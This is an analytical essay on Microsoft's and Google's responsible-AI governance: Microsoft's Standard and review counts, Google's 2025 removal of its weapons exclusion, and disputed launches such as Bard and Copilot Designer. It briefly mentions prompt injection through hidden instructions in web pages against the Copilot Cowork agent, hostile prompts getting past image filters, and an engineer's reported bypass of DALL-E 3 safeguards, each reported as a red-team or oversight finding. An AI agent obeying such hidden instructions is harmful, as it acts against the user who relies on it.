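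Finally, Microsoft separates core requirements from scenario requirements. Core requirements always apply to technology in a given layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its features or uses trigger extra duties. Those extra duties are the scenario requirements, which apply in set cases such as agentic AI or frontier models. For the most capable models, they set the same expectations as Microsoft's separate Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives another example, systems with the strongest cyber capabilities, which face some of the company's strictest measures.

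A team building a consumer chatbot that remembers past conversations and can book a hotel would meet the core requirements for applications, the scenario requirements for agents, and probably those for sensitive interactions. A team building a spam filter would skip both sets of scenario requirements.

Microsoft can now change its rules faster because it can rewrite those for agents without revising those for every other product, and it plans to update the requirements regularly. But outsiders have less to examine, because the 2022 release gave the requirements word for word, while the 2026 transparency report describes how Microsoft has organized them.

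### The Sensitive Interactions Policy

The Sensitive Interactions Policy is one of the new sets of scenario requirements. It covers AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers users and adapts to them from one session to the next. Microsoft is concerned that people may become emotionally dependent on such a product or trust its answers too much. The company found that nearly one in five health-related conversations with Copilot involved people assessing their own symptoms.

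Under the policy, teams must use techniques that prevent the product from behaving as though it were human. They must also set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. In its consumer products, Microsoft uses standing instructions to the model, filters for harmful content, and prepared ways of responding to talk of suicide. It also limits access by age and offers parental controls.

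These duties would make little sense as core requirements, because a program that ranks search results doesn't hold conversations through which a user could form a bond with it. The duties are more specific than principles but still leave much to judgement, because "emotional entanglement" has no obvious unit of measurement and Microsoft's summary of the policy gives no threshold.

Microsoft's guidance advises product designers to avoid describing agents as team members and not to suggest that an AI has emotions, consciousness or social bonds. Microsoft does not present this advice as part of the policy, but a reviewer could search a chatbot's replies for such claims. Users' dependence is harder to test for before release because it develops over weeks or months. Microsoft is still discussing with academics and other companies how to define these psychological risks and measure whether safeguards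 reduce them.

### What Google's 2018 principles told a product team

Google described its seven objectives in 2018 as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but Kelleher (2018) reported the announcement under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

Google's fairness principle gave product teams little specific guidance. Google promised to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender and income, and added that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple and differs between cultures. A speech-to-text team could not have learned from this which speakers to test or how large a gap in accuracy between them to accept. Google's Responsible Innovation team and the senior reviewers above it had to decide such questions, and they built up precedents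 one case at a time. Meta's "five pillars" of responsible AI were similarly general.

Google's four exclusions were more definite, though some were clearer than others. A reviewer could easily apply the ban on weapons to a missile guidance system. Software that labels objects in drone footage, the subject of Project Maven, is a harder case, because a person may or may not use the labels to choose a target. The surveillance exclusion depended on "internationally accepted norms", which governments dispute. The exclusion for overall harm had an exception for large benefits, so applying it required judgement.

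Even so, unlike the objectives, the list let employees who objected to a project point to a sentence and ask why it did not apply. Managers then had to argue about the project's purpose before they could argue about its value.

Google has since written detailed requirements too, separate from its principles. According to its February 2025 report, Google requires applications that generate audio or video to include a reliable way to mark the output as AI-made, such as its SynthID watermark. Applications for minors may have to offer parental supervision. Compliance with such rules is as easy to check as compliance with Microsoft's, so the two companies differ mainly in how much they have published about how their principles lead to requirements.

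### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The change removed the whole passage on applications Google would not pursue, which *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed from screenshots of the earlier page. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights.

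Google still commits to weighing whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and to considering whether it is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for a specific customer. Before 2025, this weighing did not apply to weapons, which Google had ruled out regardless of the benefits. Google now weighs proposed military uses in the same way as any other project, and a large enough expected benefit can justify them.

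James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in a blog post:

- AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use.
- The G7 and other bodies had published common principles, which companies could now follow.
- Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead.
- Companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

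The first two are sensible reasons to update a seven-year-old document, but they do not explain why Google removed a ban on weapons. Only the last two are relevant to that decision. They amount to an argument that refusing military work leaves it to less scrupulous states, a serious position that many people in democratic countries hold. But Google did not make the argument openly. The post never mentions weapons or surveillance, and when Bloomberg asked for comment, a spokesperson sent its reporters the same post.

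In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center called Google's new AI commitments imprecise and urged the company to honour the old ones. It cited evidence that AI was already causing harm in bombings and other warfare. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, said in *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) that Google had set a "dangerous precedent", and pointed to the use of AI for mass surveillance and discrimination.

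The complaint about vagueness is strong, although the press had also called the 2018 text vague. Google's change matters as a precedent because other companies could cite it when their own staff ask for limits. Some reports also drew attention to politics. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that one led to the other.

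In May 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, named Google among eight companies with agreements on the use of AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). That June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had left over the company's military contracts. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, had resigned for similar reasons.

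The 2018 list might not have prevented the agreement, since Google had always said it would work with militaries on things other than weapons. But reviewers would have had to ask whether a use counted as a weapon or as unlawful surveillance. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". That claim is defensible for the general weighing of benefits and risks, which dates from 2018, but not for the exclusions.

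### Who can rewrite the rules

Google's executives had the power to change the principles. Pichai published the first text, and Manyika and Hassabis announced the second in a post that doesn't mention a vote by Alphabet's board or approval from outside the company. Google had split up the team that applied the principles a year before that announcement. It had never promised that the text was permanent, and in 2018 it declared a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

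Microsoft can also change its own rules. It called the 2022 Standard a "living document", and employees drafted every version. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI companies describe their safeguards, Microsoft wrote that the Office of Responsible AI updates its restricted uses periodically. The office can therefore add or remove prohibitions.

A detailed rule is easier to check than a principle, but its owner can change it at least as easily, and outsiders may be less likely to notice. Google's list was short and public, so advocacy groups objected within two days of its removal. If a Microsoft product team raised its permitted fairness gap from 5 points to 10, the Standard's text would not change, because it doesn't include that number.

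Both companies hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which means that outside auditors have examined how they run their programmes for certain products. These audits can show that a team followed its procedure, but they do not determine how large a fairness gap is acceptable.

Law restricts the companies more firmly than their own policies do. The European Union bans social scoring, for example, so the practice would remain illegal there even if Microsoft changed its own list of restricted uses. No such law required Google to keep its pledge on weapons.

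## How a product or customer deal was reviewed before release

Microsoft has two central reviews that a product may have to pass before release. Its Sensitive Uses review examines AI systems of any type that could seriously affect people's life chances, safety or rights, and a separate release review covers generative AI products and features. Google relied on AI Principles reviews until January 2024, when it split up the team that ran them. Reviewers at both companies rejected some projects and put conditions on others. Microsoft publishes how many cases it reviews, but its totals do not show how many it refused or changed.

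### Which cases Microsoft's staff must report

Employees must report an AI system for Sensitive Uses review, as Microsoft explained in its 2024 transparency report, if its reasonably foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft gave an example of each:

- The system could have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. One example is software that decides which patients get priority for healthcare.
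- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alarm in a factory might if it failed.
- It could restrict people's human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces, for instance, could interfere with the right to assemble.

The criteria include possible misuse, so a team cannot avoid review by describing a harmless purpose. For example, software that copies voices can help people with impaired speech, but a fraudster could also use it.

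Microsoft also seems to have widened the first criterion. In the older process described on Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, it covered systems that might directly deny someone a service such as a loan, housing or medical care. Software that moves patients up or down a waiting list may not deny anyone care, but it clearly meets the current criterion.

Microsoft can refuse a case that meets one of the criteria. Microsoft's Owen Larter told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company's governance team reviews "whether we can move forward" with such cases, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

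### How a police request went through the review

The training page describes one request from start to finish. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up prison check-in, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. A Microsoft employee entered all three uses in a central tool, which sent them to the local responsible-AI champion.

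The champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales staff and the customer. At this stage champions also look for similar cases, because an earlier decision may answer the question. In this case the reviewers wanted more expertise, so they took all three uses to a working group of Aether, the advisory committee.

The working group decided on each use separately. It would not support the traffic stops because it considered the technology too immature for them. Studies had found that facial recognition was more likely to misidentify women and people from minority groups, and a false match at the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest.

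Microsoft did agree to build a trial version for the prison, on several conditions. People had to keep control over the system, and the agency had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and consult Microsoft again before using the system for anything else. These conditions deal with errors, which are easier to control indoors than at the roadside, but not with the fact that prisoners can hardly refuse a scan, which is a human rights concern even when the system works perfectly.

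The request may be the California police case that Microsoft described in 2021, since both involved officers on patrol and Microsoft called both proposals premature. Microsoft turned down the deal in the California account, but on the training page the customer dropped the traffic stops after Microsoft explained its concerns.

### Who advises on a case and what they can require

A Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI now handles the cases. Its members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law, cybersecurity and social science. The team takes particularly high-impact cases to the Sensitive Uses Panel, which brings in experts from across the company on human rights, privacy and other subjects.

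Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that the team's reviews end in requirements, which often go beyond those in the Responsible AI Standard. A year later, the company used the weaker word "guidance".

Smart Impression, which uses a language model to draft the summary of a radiologist's report, had to meet such requirements. The main risk was that the summary would not match the radiologist's findings. The product team therefore keeps the feature off until a radiologist asks for it, and a draft cannot enter a patient's record until the radiologist approves it.

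More than 100 radiologists took part in a private trial that covered 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. The drafts therefore seem to have been useful, but these rates are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a hurried radiologist may approve a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft says that when it reviews health products, it often looks for ways to reduce excessive trust in AI.

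Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, went through review because it can act on a user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team and the company's AI Red Team identified several risks, including that someone could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document.

The product team responded by making Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original instructions. The exception makes the agent more convenient but weakens the safeguard, since a user who gives broad permission at the start may not see an email before it goes out. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered it to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

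All these products eventually reached users, so they are good evidence that reviewers can change a product but little evidence of how often reviewers stop one.

### Disputed cases and the review of synthetic voices

In the older process, the working group could pass a difficult case to the full Aether committee, which advised Microsoft's senior leadership team. The leadership team made the final decision on cases that were new and likely to have a large impact. Microsoft's later accounts of the Sensitive Uses Panel do not describe a similar route, but at least one of the panel's cases reached the company's president.

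That case concerned Custom Neural Voice, software that can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, as Natasha Crampton told Reuters in a story that appeared in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Microsoft fully released the software in February 2021, with restrictions on who could buy it and how they could use it:

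- Customers had to apply for access and keep to a defined set of acceptable uses.
- Microsoft had to verify that the person whose voice the software copied had consented.
- A team that included trained responsible-AI champions had to approve each purchase.
- Technical controls helped to ensure that the speaker took part in creating the voice.

Customers have used the software for entertainment and advertising. AT&T, for example, built an in-store attraction with the voice of Bugs Bunny. Microsoft's current rules for the service forbid customers from imitating political figures in ways that could mislead the public.

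The long review is good evidence that the panel could delay a commercially valuable product, but it doesn't show whether the panel could have refused the release if Smith had wanted it. The conditions also require continuing work, because a customer may state an acceptable purpose on the application form and later use the voice for something else. Microsoft can require customers of its restricted services to confirm that their information is still accurate.

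### The 2022 limits on facial analysis

Microsoft later used its controls on synthetic voices as a model for facial recognition. From 21 June 2022 new customers had to apply for access, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Anyone could still use the simpler tools that find a face in a picture or detect whether it is blurred.

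Microsoft immediately stopped offering new customers the emotion, gender and age features it had decided to retire, and it gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Besides the scientific doubts about reading emotions, the company was concerned that customers could use such features to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

But Microsoft kept the technology for some of its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. The scientific objection that guesses about people's moods are unreliable applies there too, but a wrong guess is likely to do less harm. It may lead a blind user to misread a conversation, rather than lead an employer to reject a job applicant. Microsoft therefore had a reasonable case for the exception, provided that the app makes clear how uncertain the guesses are.

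The Sensitive Uses team also advises on other high-impact proposals to infer emotions, including those that do not use faces. For instance, a product said to detect anger in a caller's voice raises many of the same questions.

### Release reviews for generative AI

Before release, Microsoft reviews a writing assistant that uses generative AI even if it meets none of the three Sensitive Uses criteria. The product team first identifies the risks, tests for them and adds safeguards. Experts from across the company then examine the results and can recommend or require changes. If they find a gap, they work with the product team and its leaders to agree on further safeguards.

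Microsoft recently changed how it sorts these cases. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. This helps people who are not experts in AI risk. An engineer, for example, can easily say whether a product remembers its users but may find it harder to judge whether the product is "high risk".

With this approach, a product could get too light a review because of a wrong answer or a risk that none of the questions covers. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes but has not said in its account of the change how many they find.

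When engineers in Microsoft's IT department register an AI system, some of their answers trigger extra requirements, for example if they plan to release it outside the company. Before launch, they complete a longer release assessment covering the system's data, its possible harms and the safeguards against them. The department had more than 80 AI projects under way when Microsoft described the process.

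Microsoft's tests of MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025, are an example of the evidence reviewers receive. The developers first tested the model without filters and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful images. They then added filters, tested again with harder prompts and a public benchmark, and strengthened the filters where harmful images still got through.

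Finally, the developers looked at risks to children. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce pictures of children even if the user hadn't asked for them, so the developers made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. Reviewers examined the results at each stage of release.

Microsoft described most of the remaining problems as mild or ambiguous but gave no failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how strict its standard was. It was more precise about Phi-4, a family of small models that it began releasing in December 2024. In 27% of test prompts, a version with speech input inferred sensitive attributes from the speaker's voice, most often personality or place of origin. Instructing the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. But Microsoft also released the model for others to run themselves, and developers who leave out the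 instruction lose that protection.

### The Emerging Technologies programme

Reviewers need a basis for judging products with abilities that existing rules do not cover. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched the Emerging Technologies programme to study such abilities early and advise the teams working on them. Its first subjects included AI that remembers users and agents that can operate a computer.

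The Sensitive Uses team had already drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents in 2024. That year it also reviewed Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot. Testers checked whether the chatbot could mimic a real person, and the product team added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices.

Early guidance lets a team change its design before it has spent months on a product. It is also easier to revise than a company-wide rule, which helps when nobody yet knows how people will use a new capability. But Microsoft distinguishes this guidance from formal policy, so teams probably have more freedom to depart from it. It can later become a requirement in the Responsible AI Standard.

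### What Microsoft's review counts mean

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team processed more than 1,900 submissions between 2019 and June 2026. More than 450 of them, roughly a quarter, arrived in the final twelve months. The weekly averages below are Microsoft's totals divided by the number of weeks in each period.

| Type of review | Period | Cases | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses | July 2019 to January 2021 | just over 200 | 2 to 3 |
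| Sensitive Uses | 2023 | 300 | 6 |
| Sensitive Uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | 9 |
| Generative AI releases | 2024 | more than 1,300 | 25 |
| Generative AI releases | July 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 2,500 | 48 |

The number of Sensitive Uses cases Microsoft receives each year has grown steadily, from 300 in 2023 to 450 in the latest year. Microsoft had received just over 900 in total by the time of its 2024 report. If that total ran to the end of 2023, about 550 more arrived in the following eighteen months, or about 370 a year.

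Early in the pandemic, the increase came partly from customers who wanted to use AI against Covid-19. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the year to June 2026, more than 30% of cases involved agents or other AI that can act with some independence.

About 130 of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers. Roughly 28 of those were in healthcare and life sciences and 13 in financial services. Microsoft reviewed about one custom financial system a month under this process, a small number for a company with so many business customers. It may build few such systems, or its staff may not report all of them.

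The two types of review overlap, so adding their totals would probably count some products twice. A specialist team could plausibly study nine cases a week in some depth, particularly if it can settle the simpler ones by following earlier decisions. At 48 a week, Microsoft needs more automated sorting and more help from champions.

Neither these figures nor the chapters on release decisions in Microsoft's 2024, 2025 and 2026 transparency reports show how many cases the company refused or changed. The chapters do describe individual products that changed after review. Microsoft has also said that it declined some opportunities and advised some teams to stop, but outsiders cannot calculate how often.

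The number of refusals would be hard to interpret even if Microsoft published it. The police request led to one rejection and two conditional approvals, and the customer withdrew the rejected use. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers were lenient, or that staff had learned which proposals would fail and stopped making them. A more useful report would show how many cases Microsoft approved unchanged, approved with conditions and refused, and would list withdrawn proposals separately.

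### How Google's AI Principles reviews worked

A Google product team could request a review before launch, according to the company's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Reviewers then followed a set procedure to identify possible harms and rate the risk. They considered how badly a product failure would harm people and society, and consulted the records of earlier cases.

If the reviewers found a medium or high risk, such as a privacy problem, they worked with the product team to reduce it. They could approve the project, with or without conditions or recommendations, or reject it. New applications that might affect several parts of the company went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, the committee of senior executives, for a final decision.

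The word "request" leaves some doubt about whether every product needed a review. In 2021 the council required one for any launch of a large language model. This suggests that other products could sometimes launch without a full review, since the requirement would otherwise have been unnecessary.

Google also put research projects through the process. According to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI*, one of the first reviews, in 2018, led Google to modify a project on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from video. Reviewers also examined a dataset of Wikipedia biographies that researchers had assembled to test translation software for gender bias. They recommended that the researchers publish a document explaining how the dataset was built and tested.

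Google completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, about ten a week. One of them covered its Bard chatbot, according to OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team had a similar weekly rate in 2025–26, but Google's reviews were not limited to uses with especially serious consequences.

Google has also referred to "thousands" of AI Principles reviews since 2019. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that 500 was more than double the previous year's total. The larger figure probably includes reviews by Google Cloud and other divisions. Like Microsoft, Google does not separate approvals from refusals in either figure.

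### Google's limits on generating images of people

One of Google's best-documented reviews covered Imagen and Parti, two models that create images from written descriptions. The reviewers recognised that realistic pictures of people could lead to deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked the models from generating people, even in early tests by its own staff.

The staff were disappointed, particularly because other companies' models could produce such pictures. Researchers looking for a way to relax the rule generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the ones that looked real. The software worked well, so Google began to allow pictures of people as long as the faces weren't photorealistic.

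This reduced the danger of deepfakes but did nothing about stereotypes. In early tests Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to follow Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Google reported in 2022 that it had decided not to release the model to the public without further safeguards.

The review kept a model from the public while competitors were offering similar tools. It also led Google to replace a complete ban with a narrower rule once the company had evidence that the narrower rule would work. However, Google's decision not to release the model applied "at this time", which left the company free to release it later.

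### The lending deal that Google Cloud declined

In September 2020 a financial company asked Google Cloud for AI that would help it decide whom to lend money to. Google thought such systems could become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share. But in October a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, according to a Reuters story published by Euronews. They reasoned that the AI would learn from past lending decisions and could repeat the discrimination in them.

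The committee also barred similar deals until researchers had found better ways to handle bias. It told the sales staff that Google Cloud still hoped to offer credit products one day.

Google's account of its pause on credit projects supports the main point, but it lists only four senior executives on the deal committee. Reuters may have counted everyone who took part in the discussion.

The reviewers turned down a paying customer in a field where Google hoped to grow, then applied the decision to other customers. This is stronger evidence of independence than refusing business Google didn't want. But both accounts depend on what Google told outsiders, and neither names the customer, who could have given another view of why the deal ended.

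Google had also held back new services that read emotions. Its Advanced Technology Review Council decided in 2020 that they could be insensitive, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. But a Google service launched in 2015 already sorted photographs by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and a Cloud committee placed it under review only in 2021. Microsoft's 2022 decision was more difficult in that it took emotion-reading features away from existing customers.

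Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such decisions alone. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said a transparent and independent ethics committee might be the best solution, but considered this unrealistic and favoured outside oversight. The public learned of the lending decision because Google's staff chose to discuss it, and a company has less reason to publicise a case in which its executives overruled the reviewers.

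### What replaced Google's reviews after 2024

When Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, Jen Gennai stopped leading it and 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* (2024) later described a process with four phases: Research, Design, Govern and Share. The first two cover developing ideas and products, and the other two cover risk assessment, testing, monitoring and openness about the results. Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, signed the document.

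By February 2025, Google was using a catalogue of AI risks alongside evaluations before launch. It based both on its own research, published in more than 300 papers, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025). Google now also uses automated attacks and expert reviews to find possible harms, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*.

Checks at several stages can catch problems that a single review before launch would miss, because some problems appear only when people start using a product. Automated tests can also cover far more prompts than a small team could try by hand. But outsiders have a harder time telling who is responsible when a product causes harm. Under the old system, a central team examined the project and the executives' council settled the hardest cases. Now the problem could lie in the model, the application or the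 monitoring after launch, and separate forums review the first two.

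## Launches that staff objected to

Between 2022 and 2024, employees at Microsoft and Google objected to three generative AI products: Bing Image Creator, Bard and Copilot Designer. The companies released the first two and kept the third on the market, though they made changes or limited access. The disputes became public because employees talked to reporters, leaked internal documents or published letters.

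Successful interventions rarely leak, because an employee whose warning succeeds has little reason to call a journalist. The two companies have carried out thousands of reviews, so three disputes cannot show how often reviews fail. The disputes are better evidence of how much authority reviewers had when executives wanted to move fast.

### Bing Image Creator and living artists

Microsoft built Bing Image Creator on DALL-E, a model from its partner OpenAI that generates images from text. In 2022 Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which the company closed the following year, wrote a memo about the tool's risks. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes the test result that worried the team most. Typing only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work.

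The team also thought that few artists had agreed to let developers train models on their work. OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made, which the team considered ethically suspect when an image closely copied someone else's work.

The memo included two proposals:

- Microsoft could stop users from entering the names of living artists.
- It could create a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for that artist's name.

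The second idea would have required agreements with artists and a way to pay them, so Microsoft had a reason not to delay the launch for it. Blocking artists' names would have been much simpler, although users could still have described an artist's style.

The team based much of its case on Microsoft's own interests. It warned that complaints from artists could damage the brand and recommended acting before that happened. This was sensible for a team that had to persuade executives, but it also made the problem look like a commercial risk, which executives are used to accepting when they expect a large enough return.

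Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and released the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff.

Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft may have made changes other than the two the team proposed. But Microsoft did not specify its changes in the reply that Platformer reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made it harder to imitate a living artist. Platformer also did not identify the executive who approved the launch.

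Launching first in a few countries was itself a precaution, since Microsoft could find faults before most people had access. It protected artists less, because a picture made in one country can circulate everywhere.

The memo also concerned a type of harm that does not clearly fall under Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review. The company's examples for the review's criterion on life opportunities involve AI that makes decisions about a particular person, and an image generator makes no decision about the artist it imitates. A reviewer could still argue that losing commissions to the generator affects the artist's life opportunities.

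In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a competing image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million of its images improperly. The Ethics and Society team had identified a dispute over training data before it reached court, although the lawsuit did not involve Microsoft and Getty's accusation does not prove that the team was right about the law.

### The warnings about Bard

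OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Google's management, which declared a "code red" and moved staff to generative AI. Google responded with a chatbot called Bard. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

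Bloomberg reviewed internal documents and spoke to 18 current and former Google employees, according to Android Authority's *Bard is 'cringeworthy' and 'worse than useless' Google employees claim* (2023). One employee warned that Bard's answers about scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Another objection was that its instructions for landing a plane would have caused a crash. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) reports this objection, also citing Bloomberg.

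In March, members of Google's Responsible Innovation team also raised concerns through the company's official process, submitting a risk evaluation that concluded Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, the team's director, overruled the evaluation.

In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, published after Google had renamed Bard to Gemini, an anonymous former senior Google employee alleged that the reviewers had called the chatbot unsafe and advised Google not to turn it on. The employee also alleged that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to the company's leaders.

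If Gennai removed the advice against launching, executives may have made the decision without knowing that the reviewers opposed it. But the alleged edits may instead have corrected mistakes or added missing information. Fox Business quotes neither the original nor the edited version, so its readers cannot tell which happened.

### Gennai's and Google's replies

In a statement quoted in InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*, Gennai said the decision to launch Bard was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups also took part. HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless* reports that people above her chose to release Bard as an experiment with "appropriate disclaimers".

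Gennai's account fits Google's usual process, which left hard cases to more senior people. If it is accurate, the word "overruled" overstates her responsibility. She forwarded a product that her own staff considered unready, and more powerful executives then approved it.

Gennai also defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that Google did not typically put demonstrations through the same review steps. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business rejected this explanation in crude terms. A Google spokesperson told the outlet that the claims were old, reflected one former employee's view and misrepresented how Google launches AI products. In April 2023, another spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, had said that Google was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

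In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council ruled that large language models needed a full review before launch. Bard ran on such a model, so the argument about previews is hard to reconcile with that rule. Google did not necessarily break the rule, though, since even the former employee says that Bard went through an AI Principles review. The council did not require the result to be favourable, so executives could read the reviewers' objections and launch anyway.

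### What Google released

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to members of the public in the United States and the United Kingdom who signed up. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023), both vice-presidents at Google, wrote that the company had taken precautions by limiting the length of conversations, warning users that Bard would make mistakes and giving them a button for checking answers in its search engine. They included an answer in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong.

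These measures limited how many people saw bad answers and included warnings to be careful. They were less suited to the dangers employees had reported, because someone who asks a chatbot about scuba diving may not know enough to recognise a fatal mistake.

Calling Bard an "experiment" was accurate, but it may also have helped Google. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products with that label, according to Android Authority. Safety and ethics staff also said they had been told not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to "kill" them. If so, Google's managers had decided that Bard would launch before the reviewers finished their work, and the reviewers could influence only how it launched.

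The staff who objected, or their colleagues, did have some influence on Bard. In its 2023 progress update, Google wrote that it had tested for situations in which users might mistake Bard for a person. It then restricted the chatbot's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human.

Bard's product lead told First Round Review that the harshest criticism he received came from colleagues, but that others inside Google supported the team and early users told him how Bard had helped them. One was a plumber who used it to explain the cost of a new water heater to customers. The team also accepted limits on what Bard would do. For some breaking news, for example, the team preferred that Bard decline to answer rather than give an unfair summary.

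He looked for recruits who had a "bias to action" and cared about reducing harm. He thought that people who opposed everything might not help at that stage, although he valued that role in other teams. This is a reasonable way to staff a new product, but it makes independent reviewers more necessary, because a team chosen for speed is less likely to decide on its own to wait.

### Complaints about Google's review process

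The former employee also described practical weaknesses in Google's reviews. Staff submitted cases through an online form called CHAOS (Case Assessment and Operation Sync). The form sent no alerts, and reviewers had no deadline unless a launch was approaching, so a case could wait while the person assigned to it was away. Some reviewers had no technical background. Product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to run a test because the two groups had different managers.

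The same person said that after the team moved into the compliance department, risk assessments focused less on harm to users and more on risk to Google's business. Google tied AI reviews more closely to company-wide risk management in 2023, which fits this claim, but it wrote that reviewers still assessed harms such as unfair bias, stereotypes and misinformation. Reviewers can consider both kinds of risk, and Google has not published the Bard assessment, which would show how much weight each received.

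### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft later renamed Bing Image Creator Copilot Designer and gave it a newer OpenAI model, DALL-E 3. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) confirms that the two were the same product. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing Copilot Designer on his own initiative in November 2023, so he had no role in approving the product and no formal power to delay it.

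In early December Jones found what he considered a way round some of the model's safeguards. He took his concerns to a widening group of people over the next three months, as Jones (2024) recounts in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, his letter to a committee of Microsoft's board:

- He reported the weakness to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did.
- On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted it deleted, and he complied.
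- On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington state.
- On 14 February he posted his findings on an internal Microsoft forum, where they received more than 70,000 views.
- On 6 March he wrote to the board committee and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

During this period he also sent reports to the Office of Responsible AI and met senior managers of Copilot Designer.

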